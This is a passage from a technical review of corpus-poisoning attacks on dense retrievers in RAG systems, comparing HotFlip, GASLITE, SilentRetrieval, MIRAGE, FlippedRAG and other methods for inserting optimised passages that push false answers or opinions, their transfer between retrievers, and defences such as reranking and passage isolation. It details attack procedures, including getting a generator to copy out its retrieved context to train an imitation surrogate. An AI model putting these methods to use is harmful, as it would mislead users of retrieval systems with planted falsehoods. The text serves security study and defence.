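Contriever ranks passages by dot product, so for a given question a passage's score is proportional to its vector's length times its cosine with the question. A passage with a very long vector can therefore score well on many questions, even though it can't point in the direction of thousands of them at once. In the attack without sample questions, the poisoned passages for Contriever had an average length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for ordinary passages. If an ordinary passage of average length has a cosine of 0.8 with a question, a poisoned passage of average length needs a cosine of only 0.16 to match its score, so it can be nearly irrelevant to the question. For Dragon+, which also uses the dot product, the lengths were 70.87 and 65.65, and the poisoned passage would need a cosine of 0.74.

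Zhong and colleagues tested this explanation by capping the length of every passage vector in Contriever at 1.75. The attack's HR@20 on Natural Questions fell from 99.4% to 0.6%, while the retriever's ordinary accuracy over the first 20 results dropped only from 56.7% to 53.4%. Switching to cosine similarity reduced the attack's HR@20 to zero but lowered accuracy to 49.8%.

So vector length accounts for nearly all of the attack's success on Contriever. The results for DPR and ANCE show that the dot product does not make every retriever this vulnerable. It lets an attacker raise a passage's score by lengthening its vector, but how much token swaps can lengthen the vector depends on the network.

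### Newer retrievers

Many recent retrievers adapt a large language model to produce embeddings. Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, attacked six of these and two older designs, using the faster version of HotFlip. Their Contriever is the version fine-tuned on MS MARCO, and it is the only one of the eight that ranks by dot product. The table gives HR@20, which they call ASR@20, averaged over five runs, for 50 passages optimised on the target itself.

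| Retriever | Parameters | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 110 million | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 561 million | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| Linq | 7 billion | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| GTE | 7 billion | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ReasonIR | 8 billion | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| DIVER | 4 billion | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
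| ReasonEmbed | 8 billion | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |

Even with full access, the attack succeeded on only a minority of questions for every retriever built from a language model. Larger models seem to resist it better. Li and colleagues tested three sizes of Qwen3, and HR@20 on HotpotQA fell from 25.1% with 0.6 billion parameters to 11.0% with 8 billion. The rate also fell on MS MARCO, but on Natural Questions the 4-billion version resisted the attack slightly better than the largest. However, Linq and ReasonIR are close in size and differ by 43 points on HotpotQA, so size cannot be the main explanation for the differences between families.

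Li and colleagues also measured how evenly each retriever spreads its vectors across the possible directions, using the average cosine between random pairs of passages. A high average means the vectors crowd into a narrow cone, which might help an attacker. When a large set of vectors of length 1 has an average pairwise cosine of c, the direction at its centre has an average cosine of about √c with the members. A passage at the centre of a group of questions therefore has an average cosine of about 0.89 with them if c = 0.80, but only about 0.37 if c = 0.14. Crowding also raises the scores of unpoisoned passages, so the attacker gains only if the poisoned passage's score rises more than theirs.

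On MS MARCO, retrievers with more crowded vectors were easier to poison (a correlation of 0.91). The evidence is thin because it rests on seven retrievers, all with success rates between 0 and about 10%. Li and colleagues left Contriever out of the analysis because vector length would have distorted it. They then retrained a small Qwen3 so that its average cosine on a finance collection fell from 0.80 to 0.14. The retrained model was no better at handling misspelt or reworded questions. They did not test it against poisoning, so it remains unknown whether spreading the vectors out would stop these attacks.

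GTE's zeros are also unexplained, and its developers have not published its training details. In GTE, each token can attend to the tokens on both sides of it, while most retrievers built from language models let a token attend only to earlier ones. Li and colleagues gave a small Qwen3 model the same two-sided attention and found no consistent improvement in robustness, though they retrained it on relatively little data.

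### Moving the passages

Zhong and colleagues ran the first transfer test. When passages were optimised on one retriever, a closely related one, such as the fine-tuned version of the same Contriever, returned them for fewer than 0.5% of questions, and retrievers from other families returned them for none. BM25, a standard method that ranks passages by matching words, also returned none of the passages optimised on Contriever.

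*Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* describes the question as open, although this earlier result had largely answered it. The researchers optimised sets of 10 or 50 passages on each of seven retrievers (the five in the first table above plus TAS-B and Dragon+), using both the original code and the faster version, and tested every set on all seven. In the 42 pairings of different retrievers, most success rates on Natural Questions were 0.0%, and a few pairings showed very small effects. Results on MS MARCO were similar. The attack still worked on all seven retrievers when the source and target were the same model.

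Li and colleagues repeated the test with their eight retrievers, which gives 56 pairings on each of three collections. With 50 passages, every transfer stayed below 1%, even those to Contriever, which was very easy to attack directly.

The 2026 grid is less informative than its size suggests. Only passages optimised on Contriever worked reliably against their own source, and they probably did so largely because their vectors were long. Length doesn't help against the other seven retrievers, which all use cosine. Passages optimised on GTE failed even against GTE, so their failure elsewhere is expected. The older result for the two versions of Contriever is more informative. Both use the dot product, and one is the other with further training, yet fewer than 0.5% of questions returned a transferred passage. The Amsterdam researchers suspect that HotFlip depends too closely on the source's gradients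 and that tokens have different vectors in different retrievers. If so, even the small changes from fine-tuning are enough to break the attack.

These results apply to a fairly narrow kind of attack. The passages had to work for questions the attacker had never seen, and having no single question to match pushes the search towards quirks of the model. If an attacker instead writes a readable document about one known question, its relevance may carry over to another retriever even if the optimisation does not. Each passage was also optimised against a single model, whereas attacks on image classifiers have often been optimised against several at once.

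No one in these tests trained a surrogate to imitate the target either. Li and colleagues decided against it because imitating several large retrievers would have been expensive, and because an attack might then have failed due to a poor imitation rather than a robust target. They regard attacks through imitation surrogates as an open threat.

### A stronger optimiser

Li and colleagues call their white-box setting a worst-case upper bound on the attack's effectiveness, but HotFlip is only one way to search for a passage. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) developed a stronger method, GASLITE, in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*. It also optimises a passage towards the average vector of the sample questions, but it replaces tokens at up to 20 positions for each gradient calculation instead of one, and it averages the gradient over 50 slightly altered copies of the passage to make the estimates more reliable.

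GASLITE also checks that the chosen tokens stay the same when converted to text and back. This matters because an attacker can insert only text, which the retriever splits into tokens. If the search puts the tokens "rain" and "bow" side by side, the retriever may turn them into the single token "rainbow", which has a different vector, and the optimisation is lost. Removing any one of GASLITE's main components lowered its success by 5 to 16%.

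Ben-Tov and Sharif compared the methods on nine public retrievers by trying to promote a toxic statement for 50 known questions from MS MARCO. For each question, the attacker inserted one passage containing the statement followed by either a copy of the question or an optimised string of 100 tokens. The table shows how often the passage appeared in the top ten results.

| Retriever | Similarity | Copied question | HotFlip (Zhong and colleagues' code) | GASLITE |
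|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | Cosine | 59% | 35% | 100% |
| MiniLM | Cosine | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| GTR-T5 | Cosine | 57% | 27% | 100% |
| MPNet, cosine version | Cosine | 33% | 100% | 100% |
| Arctic | Cosine | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Contriever | Dot product | 96% | 49% | 100% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned | Dot product | 59% | 73% | 100% |
| ANCE | Dot product | 31% | 100% | 100% |
| MPNet, dot-product version | Dot product | 45% | 98% | 100% |

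GASLITE's passage came first for every question on every retriever. HotFlip did worse than copying the question on three of the nine retrievers, mainly because converting its passages to text did not preserve their tokens. An evaluation that used only HotFlip could have made E5 and GTR-T5 look fairly robust.

In PoisonedRAG, copying the question did nearly as well as optimising with the retriever's weights, but the rest of each passage was already about the question's subject. White-box access helped far more in these results, where the attacker was promoting a statement unrelated to the question.

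GASLITE also did better on unseen questions. When the attacker knew only the topic, such as vaccines or mortgages, ten passages among 8.8 million reached the first ten results for more than half of the new questions on six of the nine retrievers. Attacking questions on any subject was much harder, and with 100 passages GASLITE reached 5 to 20% of them on most retrievers, while Zhong and colleagues' method stayed below 6%.

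Attackers can also adapt to some defences. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested a filter on the fine-tuned Contriever that removes any passage whose vector is longer than that of every honest passage. The filter removed ordinary GASLITE passages. When they added a penalty for vector length to the search, the new passages got past the filter and reached 9.6% of questions on a known topic, a small share but more than the older methods reached.

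The low rates for newer retrievers in Li and colleagues' study therefore show how well those models resist HotFlip, and a better search might do more damage. GASLITE put its passage in the top ten results for every known question on two retrievers derived from language models, Qwen3 (0.6 billion parameters) and Stella (1.5 billion). Ben-Tov and Sharif did not test the GTE model that scored zero. Passages from a stronger search may not transfer any better, though. In the "velvet" example, the passage failed in retriever B because the search had found the best token for retriever A.

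Their main experiments change the questions or the collection but keep the same retriever, and in these the passages do transfer. In one test, they took ten passages optimised for MiniLM on MS MARCO questions about Harry Potter and scattered them through the first of the seven novels. They then loaded all seven into OpenWebUI, a chat application that used MiniLM by default. The application split the books into passages in its own way, sometimes joining a poisoned passage to ordinary text. It still retrieved poisoned text for 65% of 20 new questions, and 35% of the answers were negative about Harry Potter. Without the optimised tokens, the hostile statement in the passages was retrieved for 5% of questions and changed none of the answers. The attacker in this case had to guess correctly that the running system used MiniLM, but did not need access to its retriever.

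## Readable documents optimised on a surrogate retriever

To make a document rank well on an unknown retriever, an attacker can start from text already about the question. In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian took the passage that ranked first for a question, edited it using gradients from a surrogate, and added a sentence with a false answer. Five other retrievers returned these documents for 57 to 73% of questions, whereas passages optimised token by token from random text had almost never transferred. This comparison overstates the benefit of the optimisation, because a passage that ranks first on one retriever may well rank highly on another without any editing.

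### Editing a passage that already ranks first

Qian keeps the edited text readable by limiting its perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a document d with tokens w₁ to wₙ,

PPL(d) = exp(−(1/n) · [ln P(w₁) + ln P(w₂ | w₁) + … + ln P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)])

The sum in the brackets is the text's log-probability, so the earlier three-token answer, at −1.02, has a perplexity of exp(1.02/3) ≈ 1.4. Ordinary passages in the Natural Questions collection average a perplexity of about 28, which means the model is about as uncertain at each token as if it were choosing among 28 equally likely ones. Qian measured perplexity with GPT-2 and set the limit at 50, because 95% of ordinary passages were below 48.6.

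The search then looks for the document d that maximises

sim(E(q), E(d)) − 0.1 · max(0, PPL(d) − 50)

where E is the surrogate's encoder and q is the question, which the attacker knows exactly. The second term is a penalty that starts at a perplexity of 50, so a document at 60 loses 1.0. The search also rejects any edit that ends above 50. The penalty is therefore zero for every edit it accepts, and serves only to steer the choice of candidates.

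The procedure has five steps:

1. Retrieve the top-ranked passage for the question and bring it to between 80 and 120 tokens.
2. Compute the gradient, pick the three positions where it is largest, and shortlist ten replacement tokens for each.
3. Try replacements at all three positions together, keeping the five best combinations in play, and score them with the full objective.
4. Accept the best one if its perplexity is within the limit, then return to step 2, for up to 500 rounds.
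5. Have a language model (Llama 2 7B) write up to five sentences that state the false answer in the passage's own style. Discard any that don't imply the answer, drift off the subject or push the perplexity over 50, and append the best of the rest.

Changing several tokens at once helps readability, since a new noun may need a new adjective. When Qian changed one token at a time, HR@10 on the surrogate fell from 84.6% to 79.8%.

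The finished documents had an average perplexity of 32.4 and took about 15 minutes each. Lowering the perplexity limit to 30 reduced HR@10 to 76.3%, and raising it to 80 increased it to 87.9%, so keeping the text readable lowers HR@10 only a little. A separate filter set at a perplexity of 50 caught 8.7% of the documents and would also flag nearly 5% of ordinary passages. Ten annotators found 14.7% of Qian's documents suspicious, compared with 7.3% of ordinary ones and 56.7% of PoisonedRAG's. With 150 documents of each kind, the difference between 14.7% and 7.3% could be due to chance.

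### Transfer to five other retrievers

Qian used Contriever to optimise one document for each of 3,452 questions, then inserted the documents unchanged among the 361,000 passages that other retrievers searched. The table gives attack success as judged by substring matching and by GPT-4, with Llama 2 7B as the generator.

| Retriever | HR@10 | ASR, string match | ASR, judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever (the surrogate itself) | 84.6% | 68.9% | 57.5% |
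| DPR | 72.8% | 55.4% | 44.1% |
| BGE-base | 67.3% | 50.2% | 40.6% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 | 64.7% | 49.6% | 39.8% |
| ColBERTv2 | 61.4% | 47.1% | 37.2% |
| Cohere embed-v3 | 57.2% | 43.8% | 34.6% |
| Average of the five targets | 64.7% | 49.2% | 39.3% |

All of these retrievers date from 2023 or earlier. For the two commercial models, Qian rebuilt the index with the vendor's embeddings, so the test covers the embedding model but not the vendor's complete search product.

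Most of the fall in judged success, from 57.5% to 39.3%, comes from retrieval. On Contriever, the attack succeeded 68 times for every 100 documents that reached the first ten results. At that rate, an HR@10 of 64.7% would give a success rate of 44%. The remaining five points may also come from ranking, because the generator in Qian's standard setup reads only the first five passages, and a transferred document could more often rank sixth to tenth.

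Qian attributes DPR's high rate to its similarity to Contriever. This explanation isn't very convincing, since DPR uses separate networks for questions and passages and Contriever doesn't. ColBERTv2 is the most different in design, because it stores a vector for every token and matches the question's tokens against them individually. The documents still transferred to it better than to Cohere's model.

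### The missing control

Interpreting these rates requires knowing how often each retriever would have returned the document without the optimisation, but Qian ran this control only on Contriever. With only a false sentence added, the original top-ranked passage reached the first ten results for 38.2% of questions, and the attack succeeded for 14.7%. The other edits therefore appear to add 46.4 points to HR@10 on the surrogate.

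Neither the main text nor the appendix gives this figure for the other five retrievers, so the published results don't show how much the edits helped on them. The edits added 26.5 points on average if those retrievers would also have returned the unedited document for 38.2% of questions, but less than five points if they would have returned it for 60%.

Even the result on Contriever is somewhat puzzling. Qian reports the same HR@10, 84.6%, for edited passages with no false sentence, with a sentence from a fixed template, and with a sentence written to fit. Yet adding a sentence to the unedited passage, which had ranked first, pushed it out of the first ten for more than 60% of questions, so it would be surprising if the edited passages lost nothing. Qian attributes the identical figures to all three versions reusing the same edited passage, which would make sense if the hit rate was measured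 before the sentence was added. In that case, 84.6% would be the rate for documents without the false sentence and 38.2% the rate for documents with it, and the gap would overstate the effect of the editing.

The objective doesn't include the sentence that comes later, either, so it is unclear why the edits should protect a passage from it. Higher similarity to the question could provide some margin. But the edited passages ranked in the top ten for only 84.6% of questions, while the originals had ranked first for all of them before Qian adjusted their length.

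One result in the appendix suggests that the optimisation has a real effect on Contriever. When Qian started from random passages in the collection instead of the top-ranked ones, HR@10 fell from 85.2% to 63.1%, so most of the documents still reached the top ten even though random passages have little relevance of their own. Testing these documents on the other retrievers would have separated the effect of optimisation from that of relevance fairly cleanly, but Qian reports no such test.

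The direct control is not hard to run. *TROPT* (2026), a software framework for optimising text against language models, includes it for every retriever it attacks. Each test inserts ten malicious passages into 8 million MS MARCO passages and searches the collection twice, once with the optimised tokens in the malicious passages and once without. However, these experiments don't test transfer.

### Larger collections and defences

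Qian tested transfer only in the collection of 361,000 passages. On Contriever, HR@10 fell slowly as the collection grew, from 86.4% with 100,000 passages to 74.2% with 21 million. Judged success fell faster, from 59.8% to 41.5%, perhaps because a larger collection contains more passages that support the correct answer. The tests with 5 million passages or more used 1,500 of the questions.

Qian also tested three defences, again on Contriever. Hybrid search combines the dense retriever with BM25's word matching. In reranking, another model reads the question together with each retrieved passage and reorders the list. In passage isolation, the generator answers from each passage separately, and the system takes the most common answer.

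| Defence | HR@10 | ASR, judged | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 57.5% | – |
| Hybrid search | 79.2% | 52.3% | Not reported |
| Reranking | 73.2% | 46.8% | 120 ms |
| Hybrid search and reranking | 67.3% | 41.5% | 120 ms |
| Isolation, 5 passages | 84.6% | 38.2% | 5 times the latency |
| Isolation, 10 passages | 84.6% | 31.4% | 10 times |
| All three, 5 passages | 67.3% | 25.6% | 6 times |
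| All three, 10 passages | 67.3% | 21.3% | 11 times |

Isolation reduced the attack's success more than either retrieval defence did, but less than one might expect. One poisoned passage has one vote in five, so it should lose whenever two other passages lead to the same answer. It may have won more often than expected because many of the other passages contained no answer.

An attacker who knows about the reranker can recover some of the loss it causes. When Qian added the reranker's score to the objective, HR@10 against reranking rose from 73.2% to 79.4% and judged success from 46.8% to 51.2%, but the attack took 42 minutes per document. The attacker's reranker was from the same family as the defender's. The original attack reached only about 68 to 69% HR@10 against two larger rerankers, and Qian did not test an adaptive attack against them.

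These documents were all optimised on the retriever under attack. An attacker who optimised them on a surrogate would start from a success rate of about 39% instead of 57.5%. If the three defences reduced that rate in the same proportion, about 17.5% of attempts would succeed with five passages, though nobody has measured this.

### Hiding a document without knowing the question

Qian's attacker needs the exact question. Li, Cao and colleagues (*Someone Hid It!*, 2026) studied an attacker who knows neither the question nor the retriever. This attacker wants to make an existing document harder to find instead of promoting a new one, and might do so by adding a few words to a publicly editable wiki page or forum thread.

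The attacker appends ten tokens to the document. Li, Cao and colleagues chose these tokens using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model, both as the surrogate and to simulate questions. They used five prompts to generate various kinds of query, such as a practical problem the document would help to solve, a one-sentence summary, or a question with the same meaning but few of the same words.

The optimisation then alternates between changing the appended tokens to make the document less similar to the closest simulated query and changing the queries to bring them closer to the document again. The attacker wants tokens that keep the document dissimilar to any query on its subject, including queries the language model did not generate.

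Li, Cao and colleagues applied the attack to every relevant document in four collections of 50,000 to 62,000 documents each, covering economics, psychology, biology and robotics. They measured Recall@50, the share of relevant documents that a retriever returns among its first 50 results. The table shows averages across the four collections.

| Retriever | Before | After | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
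| Qwen1.5, 7 billion parameters | 44.2% | 37.5% | −6.7 |
| E5-Mistral | 39.6% | 35.4% | −4.2 |
| Jina v3 | 43.4% | 40.8% | −2.6 |
| SFR-Mistral | 42.8% | 40.5% | −2.3 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 41.9% | 39.9% | −2.0 |
| Granite R2 | 33.4% | 32.3% | −1.1 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 33.3% | 32.9% | −0.4 |

The attack transferred best to a larger version of the surrogate. On the other six retrievers, the average loss was 2.1 points, so the attack hid only a small share of the documents that would otherwise have appeared. A reranker can't recover those hidden documents, because it only reorders what the retriever returns.

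The baseline is the unedited document, with no control that adds ten random tokens, so unrelated words at the end of a document might lower its rank on any retriever. Some evidence suggests that the choice of tokens matters on the larger Qwen1.5. Tokens from GCG, a gradient search similar to HotFlip, lowered Recall@50 by only 1.8 points there, even though the GCG attacker knew the real question. But on EmbeddingGemma, GCG's tokens lowered it by 1.7 points and the new method's by 2.0, so any ten unrelated tokens might do nearly as well.

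The way the method measures similarity may explain the difference. Li, Cao and colleagues found that the attack worked better when they ignored most of the surrogate network and compared only the vectors it assigns to individual tokens at its input:

similarity = average of cos(xᵢ, sⱼ) over every document token i and query token j

Li, Cao and colleagues credit most of the attack's success to the alternating optimisation, but in their results for the larger Qwen1.5, switching to the input vectors had a larger effect. Averaged over the four collections, Recall@50 was 44.2% with simulated queries alone, the same as with no attack. Adding the alternating optimisation lowered it to 43.4%, and switching to the input vectors lowered it to 37.5%.

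With this measure, each appended token contributes to the average independently of the others, so the search favours tokens whose vectors differ most from those of the query's words. Such tokens are likely to be unrelated to the subject, which other retrievers could also detect, whereas a combination tuned to the surrogate's deeper layers might have no effect on other retrievers.

Promoting a document was much harder than hiding one. Li, Cao and colleagues reversed the attack, trying to make one randomly chosen economics document appear for every economics question, but Recall@50 rose only from 0.23% to 0.60%. An irrelevant document must outscore nearly all the others to reach the top 50, whereas hiding a document only requires lowering its score below those of 50 others.

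### A theory of transfer and what it assumes

*Someone Hid It!* also offers a theoretical reason why attacks should transfer. It starts from the observation that a good retriever gives similar vectors to texts on the same topic. Li, Cao and colleagues call a retriever f precise on a topic, with gap ε and share p, if at least a share p of the texts outside the topic satisfy

sim(f(a), f(b)) ≥ sim(f(c), f(x)) + ε

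for all texts a, b and c in the topic, where x is the outside text. Suppose any two texts about volcanoes have a similarity of at least 0.6, and 90% of other texts have a similarity of at most 0.5 to every text about volcanoes. The retriever is then precise on volcanoes with ε = 0.1 and p = 0.9.

Now let g be the surrogate, f the target and d′ the edited document. The theorem's condition is that d′ has left the topic on the surrogate:

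highest sim(g(d′), g(X)) for any X in the topic ≤ lowest sim(g(Xᵢ), g(Xⱼ)) for any pair in the topic − ε_g, with ε_g > 0

The conclusion is that, with probability p, d′ is also far from the question q on the target:

sim(f(d′), f(q)) ≤ lowest sim(f(Xᵢ), f(Xⱼ)) for any pair in the topic − ε_f

In the example, a document that leaves the topic of volcanoes would have a 90% chance of a similarity of at most 0.5 to a question about them. (The printed theorem has the surrogate's similarities on the right of the last line, and the proof has the highest similarity instead of the lowest. The version above is the one that follows from the definition.)

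The argument depends on inferring that d′ is outside the topic because the surrogate places it there. This is reasonable for ordinary text, but the surrogate may misplace an adversarial document. For example, a long article on volcanoes is still about volcanoes after someone adds ten odd tokens. The share p also describes ordinary texts on other topics, and an attacker's document is not a random draw from those. The theorem therefore assumes much of what it is meant to prove, which is that the target's results will match the surrogate's on an unusual text.

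Li, Cao and colleagues tested the precision assumption using 240 generated documents on 24 topics. It held for most topics but failed for some. On the larger Qwen1.5, with no gap required, the share p was 100% for Gothic architecture but 22.2% for American politics and 1.3% for Chinese politics.

They also tested a weaker form of the conclusion. When an edit did not raise the document's similarity to the question on the surrogate, it also did not raise it on the target in 59 to 80% of cases, depending on the collection. The similarity fell by 0.05 or more in only 0.9 to 7.6% of cases. Without a random-token control, it is hard to tell how much of this agreement is due to the surrogate, since unrelated words would often lower similarity anyway.

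### Promoting a document without knowing the wording

In *MIRAGE*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) promoted false documents without knowing how users would phrase their questions. Their attacker starts from a real document and has a language model rewrite it around a false claim. The same model simulates three questions from each of six kinds of user (a beginner, a learner, an explorer, a critic, an expert and an analyst), which gives the attacker 18 target questions.

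The language model works one question from each kind of user into the document, then revises it for up to 20 rounds, with six candidates per round. Two scores guide the revision: the document's average similarity to simulated questions on a surrogate retriever, BGE-M3, and how often the document misleads a surrogate generator. The language model reads the scores of a good and a bad draft, describes why the better one works, and edits accordingly, so the process uses no gradients.

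The target system used GPT-4o mini and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 retriever that returned five passages. Chen, He and colleagues gave competing attacks the same simulated questions. They ran 1,000 trials on each collection (biomedicine, finance and news events) and inserted one document per trial. The table shows HR@5.

| Attack | BioASQ, 40,100 documents | FinQA, 2,110 documents | TiEBe, 3,110 documents |
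|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 75.7% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Simulated questions copied into the document | 69.6% | 93.1% | 99.9% |
| HotFlip on the surrogate | 66.0% | 66.8% | 98.3% |
| DIGA, a genetic search on the surrogate | 0.8% | 36.4% | 6.2% |

Copying guessed questions, which needs no surrogate, came within seven points of MIRAGE on every collection. MIRAGE's larger advantage was in persuading the generator. The paper calculates success only over trials in which the retriever returned the document, so on BioASQ its 78.3% amounts to 59.3% of all trials, compared with 39.2% for copied questions. (A separate table in the paper seems to swap two measures of success. If that table is correct, MIRAGE's figure is 53.4%.)

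Chen, He and colleagues also report a no-optimisation baseline, though only for BioASQ. A minimal version of the attack reached an HR@5 of 47.2%. Extracting the source document's main claims before rewriting it raised this to 60.4%, and working in simulated questions raised it to 65.6%, still without the surrogate retriever. Using the surrogate's score added 8.6 points, and the six kinds of user added another 6.1. Optimising for persuasion as well lowered the rate by 4.6 points, to a final 75.7%.

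Transfer also worked between other pairs of retrievers. Documents revised with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large as the surrogate reached an HR@5 of 75.1% on BGE-M3.

The attacker in these tests knows more than the phrase "query-agnostic" in the paper's title suggests. The language model that simulates questions receives the source document and the correct answer to the user's question, so the attacker knows which fact the user will ask about, but not how the question will be worded. In a harder version, the attacker alters several facts in a document without knowing which one will matter. HR@5 was then 40.2% on BioASQ, 40.5% on FinQA and 89.7% on TiEBe, and the generator gave a false claim in only 16 to 19% of all trials.

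### Why some passages transfer and others don't

These results seem to conflict with the near-zero transfer of token-optimised passages, but the experiments differ in at least four ways.

| | Token-optimised passages | SilentRetrieval | MIRAGE, one fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the question | Other sample questions | Exact wording | The fact and its correct answer |
| Text | Gibberish | Readable | Readable |
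| Inserted documents | Up to 50 for all questions | One per question | One per fact |
| Collection | Millions of passages | 361,000 passages | 2,110 to 40,100 documents |
| Transfer | Below 1% in the first 20 | 57 to 73% in the first 10 | 76 to 100% in the first 5 |

Knowing the question probably matters most for transfer. Token-optimised passages had no particular question to match, so almost all their transfer had to come from the optimisation. The documents in SilentRetrieval and MIRAGE were already on the right subject before optimisation, so their transfer rates reflect both that relevance and whatever the optimisation added.

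Readability appears to matter less. In tests by Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, HotFlip passages failed to transfer between retrievers that included BGE-M3 and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. In MIRAGE's tests, HotFlip documents transferred from BGE-M3 to a Qwen3 retriever of the same size, reaching the first five results 66% of the time on BioASQ. They were hardly readable, and GPT-4o mini flagged 86% of them as malicious. But they concerned a particular fact and competed with only 40,100 documents. Comparable unoptimised text reached the first five results 47 to 60% of the time, so HotFlip may have added as little as six points.

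Some of the optimisation may still transfer. In the harder version of MIRAGE's test, HotFlip documents reached an HR@5 of 48.9% on BioASQ, compared with 32.2% for copied questions and 40.2% for MIRAGE. On the other two collections, the three methods were within seven points of one another. *Confundo* (2026), which trains a language model to write poisoned text, suggests that the choice of surrogate also matters. Training with one retriever raised the attack's success mainly against systems that used the same retriever, while training with three also raised it against others.

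None of these studies varies the four factors one at a time while testing transfer, but Qian did vary some of them on Contriever. HR@10 was 76.3% for a document optimised for two related questions and 58.4% for one optimised for five, so the attack weakens quickly as a single document targets more questions. Inserting three documents per question instead of one raised HR@10 to 94.3%. Enlarging the collection from 361,000 passages to 21 million lowered HR@10 by only 10.4 points, so collection size alone is unlikely to explain the difference between a transfer rate of 65% and one near zero.

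## Surrogates and searches guided by the target's own outputs

In all of these attacks, the attacker picks a surrogate without learning anything about the target. An attacker who can query the target doesn't have to guess. If the system can be made to print the documents it retrieved, the attacker can train a surrogate on them to imitate the target's retriever. If it lists its sources in ranked order, the attacker can see whether an edit to a document moved it up. If the operator uses a commercial embedding model, the attacker can buy vectors from the same vendor.

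### Training a surrogate on documents the system reveals

In *FlippedRAG*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to change the opinions that a RAG system expresses on controversial questions, such as whether schools should use corporal punishment. Their attacker knows the question and can alter a few documents in the collection, but doesn't know the retriever and never sees its output directly. The attacker therefore asks the generator to copy out all the text in its context, which reveals the passages the retriever ranked highest for a given question.

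Each copied passage becomes a positive example, d⁺. The negative examples, d⁻, are passages from lower in the copied list and others from the collection. Chen, Chen and colleagues found that it helped to choose negatives that the surrogate itself ranked highly before training, because these expose its disagreements with the target. Training then minimises a contrastive loss:

L = −(1/|D|) · Σ ln [ R(q, d⁺) / (R(q, d⁺) + Σ R(q, d⁻)) ]

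Here D is the set of training examples and R(q, d) is the surrogate's relevance score, which must be greater than zero. The fraction is the positive passage's share of the total score, so lowering the loss means raising that share. Suppose the positive passage scores 6 and two negatives score 3 and 1, giving a share of 0.6 and a loss of 0.51. If training changes the scores to 8, 1 and 1, the share rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. To compute the loss, the attacker needs only the passages that the target returned, not the scores it gave them.

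The surrogate was a small BERT model with some prior training in ranking MS MARCO passages. The targets were Contriever, Co-Condenser, ANCE and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 retriever, each searching about 500,000 documents. After training, the surrogate's first ten results overlapped with the target's by 57 to 63%. Chen, Chen and colleagues don't report the overlap before training, so it is hard to say how much of it came from imitation. They also show that the surrogate and target rank passages about equally well, but equally good retrievers can still put different passages first.

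The attack provides better evidence. The attacker takes between 3 and 10 documents that already express the desired opinion, optimises 15 tokens for each one on the surrogate, and adds them to the front of the document. The optimisation also rewards fluent text that fits the document. Chen, Chen and colleagues ran the same attack with the surrogate as it was before imitation, which amounts to direct transfer. The table averages the results for pushing answers towards support and towards opposition on 30 topics. The generator, Llama 3 8B, received the first three passages.

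| Target retriever | Rise in desired opinion's share of first three results, without imitation | With imitation | Answers shifted, without imitation | With imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 29.0 points | 37.0 points | 41.7% | 53.3% |
| Co-Condenser | 14.5 points | 22.0 points | 21.7% | 38.3% |
| ANCE | 27.0 points | 35.5 points | 36.7% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3 | 9.0 points | 13.5 points | 23.3% | 35.0% |

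An answer counts as shifted if a larger language model judges it closer to the desired opinion than the original answer, so a move from opposed to neutral is enough. Imitation helped with every retriever and in both directions, by 12 percentage points on average. That is fewer than four of the 30 topics, and 7 to 10% of answers shifted when the researchers asked an unpoisoned system the same question twice. The individual comparisons are therefore unreliable, but the improvement in all eight is unlikely to be luck.

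Copying the question into the document, which requires no queries to the target, worked at least as well overall as the imitation attack. On Contriever, it shifted 56.7% of answers towards support and 66.7% towards opposition. The imitation attack shifted either 53.3% or 63.3% towards support (the paper's tables disagree) and 53.3% towards opposition. Copying the question also raised the desired opinion's share of the first three results by 46 to 47 percentage points, compared with 37 for the imitation attack.

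The imitation attack was much harder to detect. A spam filter based on word frequencies, at a setting that flagged 7% of ordinary documents, caught 98% of documents with copied questions and 25% of those with the imitation attack's optimised tokens. The rest of the text in these documents also differed, since a language model had written the text accompanying the copied questions, while the imitation attack added its tokens to existing documents.

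Chen, Chen and colleagues also tested whether the altered answers influenced people. They had 27 participants use the poisoned system and another 27 use the clean one, then asked both groups for their opinions on three topics. On a seven-point scale, the group averages differed by 0.7, 0.9 and 2.0 points in the intended direction. Each difference was statistically significant, but the groups were small and the comparison used only opinions given afterwards.

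### How much the surrogate's accuracy matters

*The Silent Saboteur* shows more clearly how much a better surrogate helps the attack. It trains the surrogate in two stages and also tests the attack without the second stage.

In the first stage, the attacker asks the target for the documents it retrieves for 6,837 MS MARCO questions. The attacker then uses the same kind of contrastive loss to train the surrogate, again a BERT model, to prefer these documents to random ones. Random documents are usually easy to reject, so this stage mostly teaches the surrogate to recognize relevance in general.

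The second stage teaches it the target's particular preferences, for which the researchers found 20 examples sufficient. For each question, they collect hard negatives, which are documents that the surrogate ranks in its own top 20 but the target leaves out of its top three. Whenever document a should rank above document b, the loss adds

max(0, m − [R(q, a) − R(q, b)])

where m is the lead that a ought to have. If m is 0.2 and a leads by only 0.05, the penalty is 0.15, and once a leads by 0.2 or more, the penalty is zero. The loss applies this rule to each pair of neighbours in the target's results, to the last of those results and each hard negative, and to each hard negative and the average of some random documents.

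Comparing neighbours requires knowing the order of the target's results. *The Silent Saboteur* defines a threat model in which the attacker learns only whether a document is among the results, not its position. But during training the attacker asks the system to list its documents in order, so the attack relies on more information than the threat model allows.

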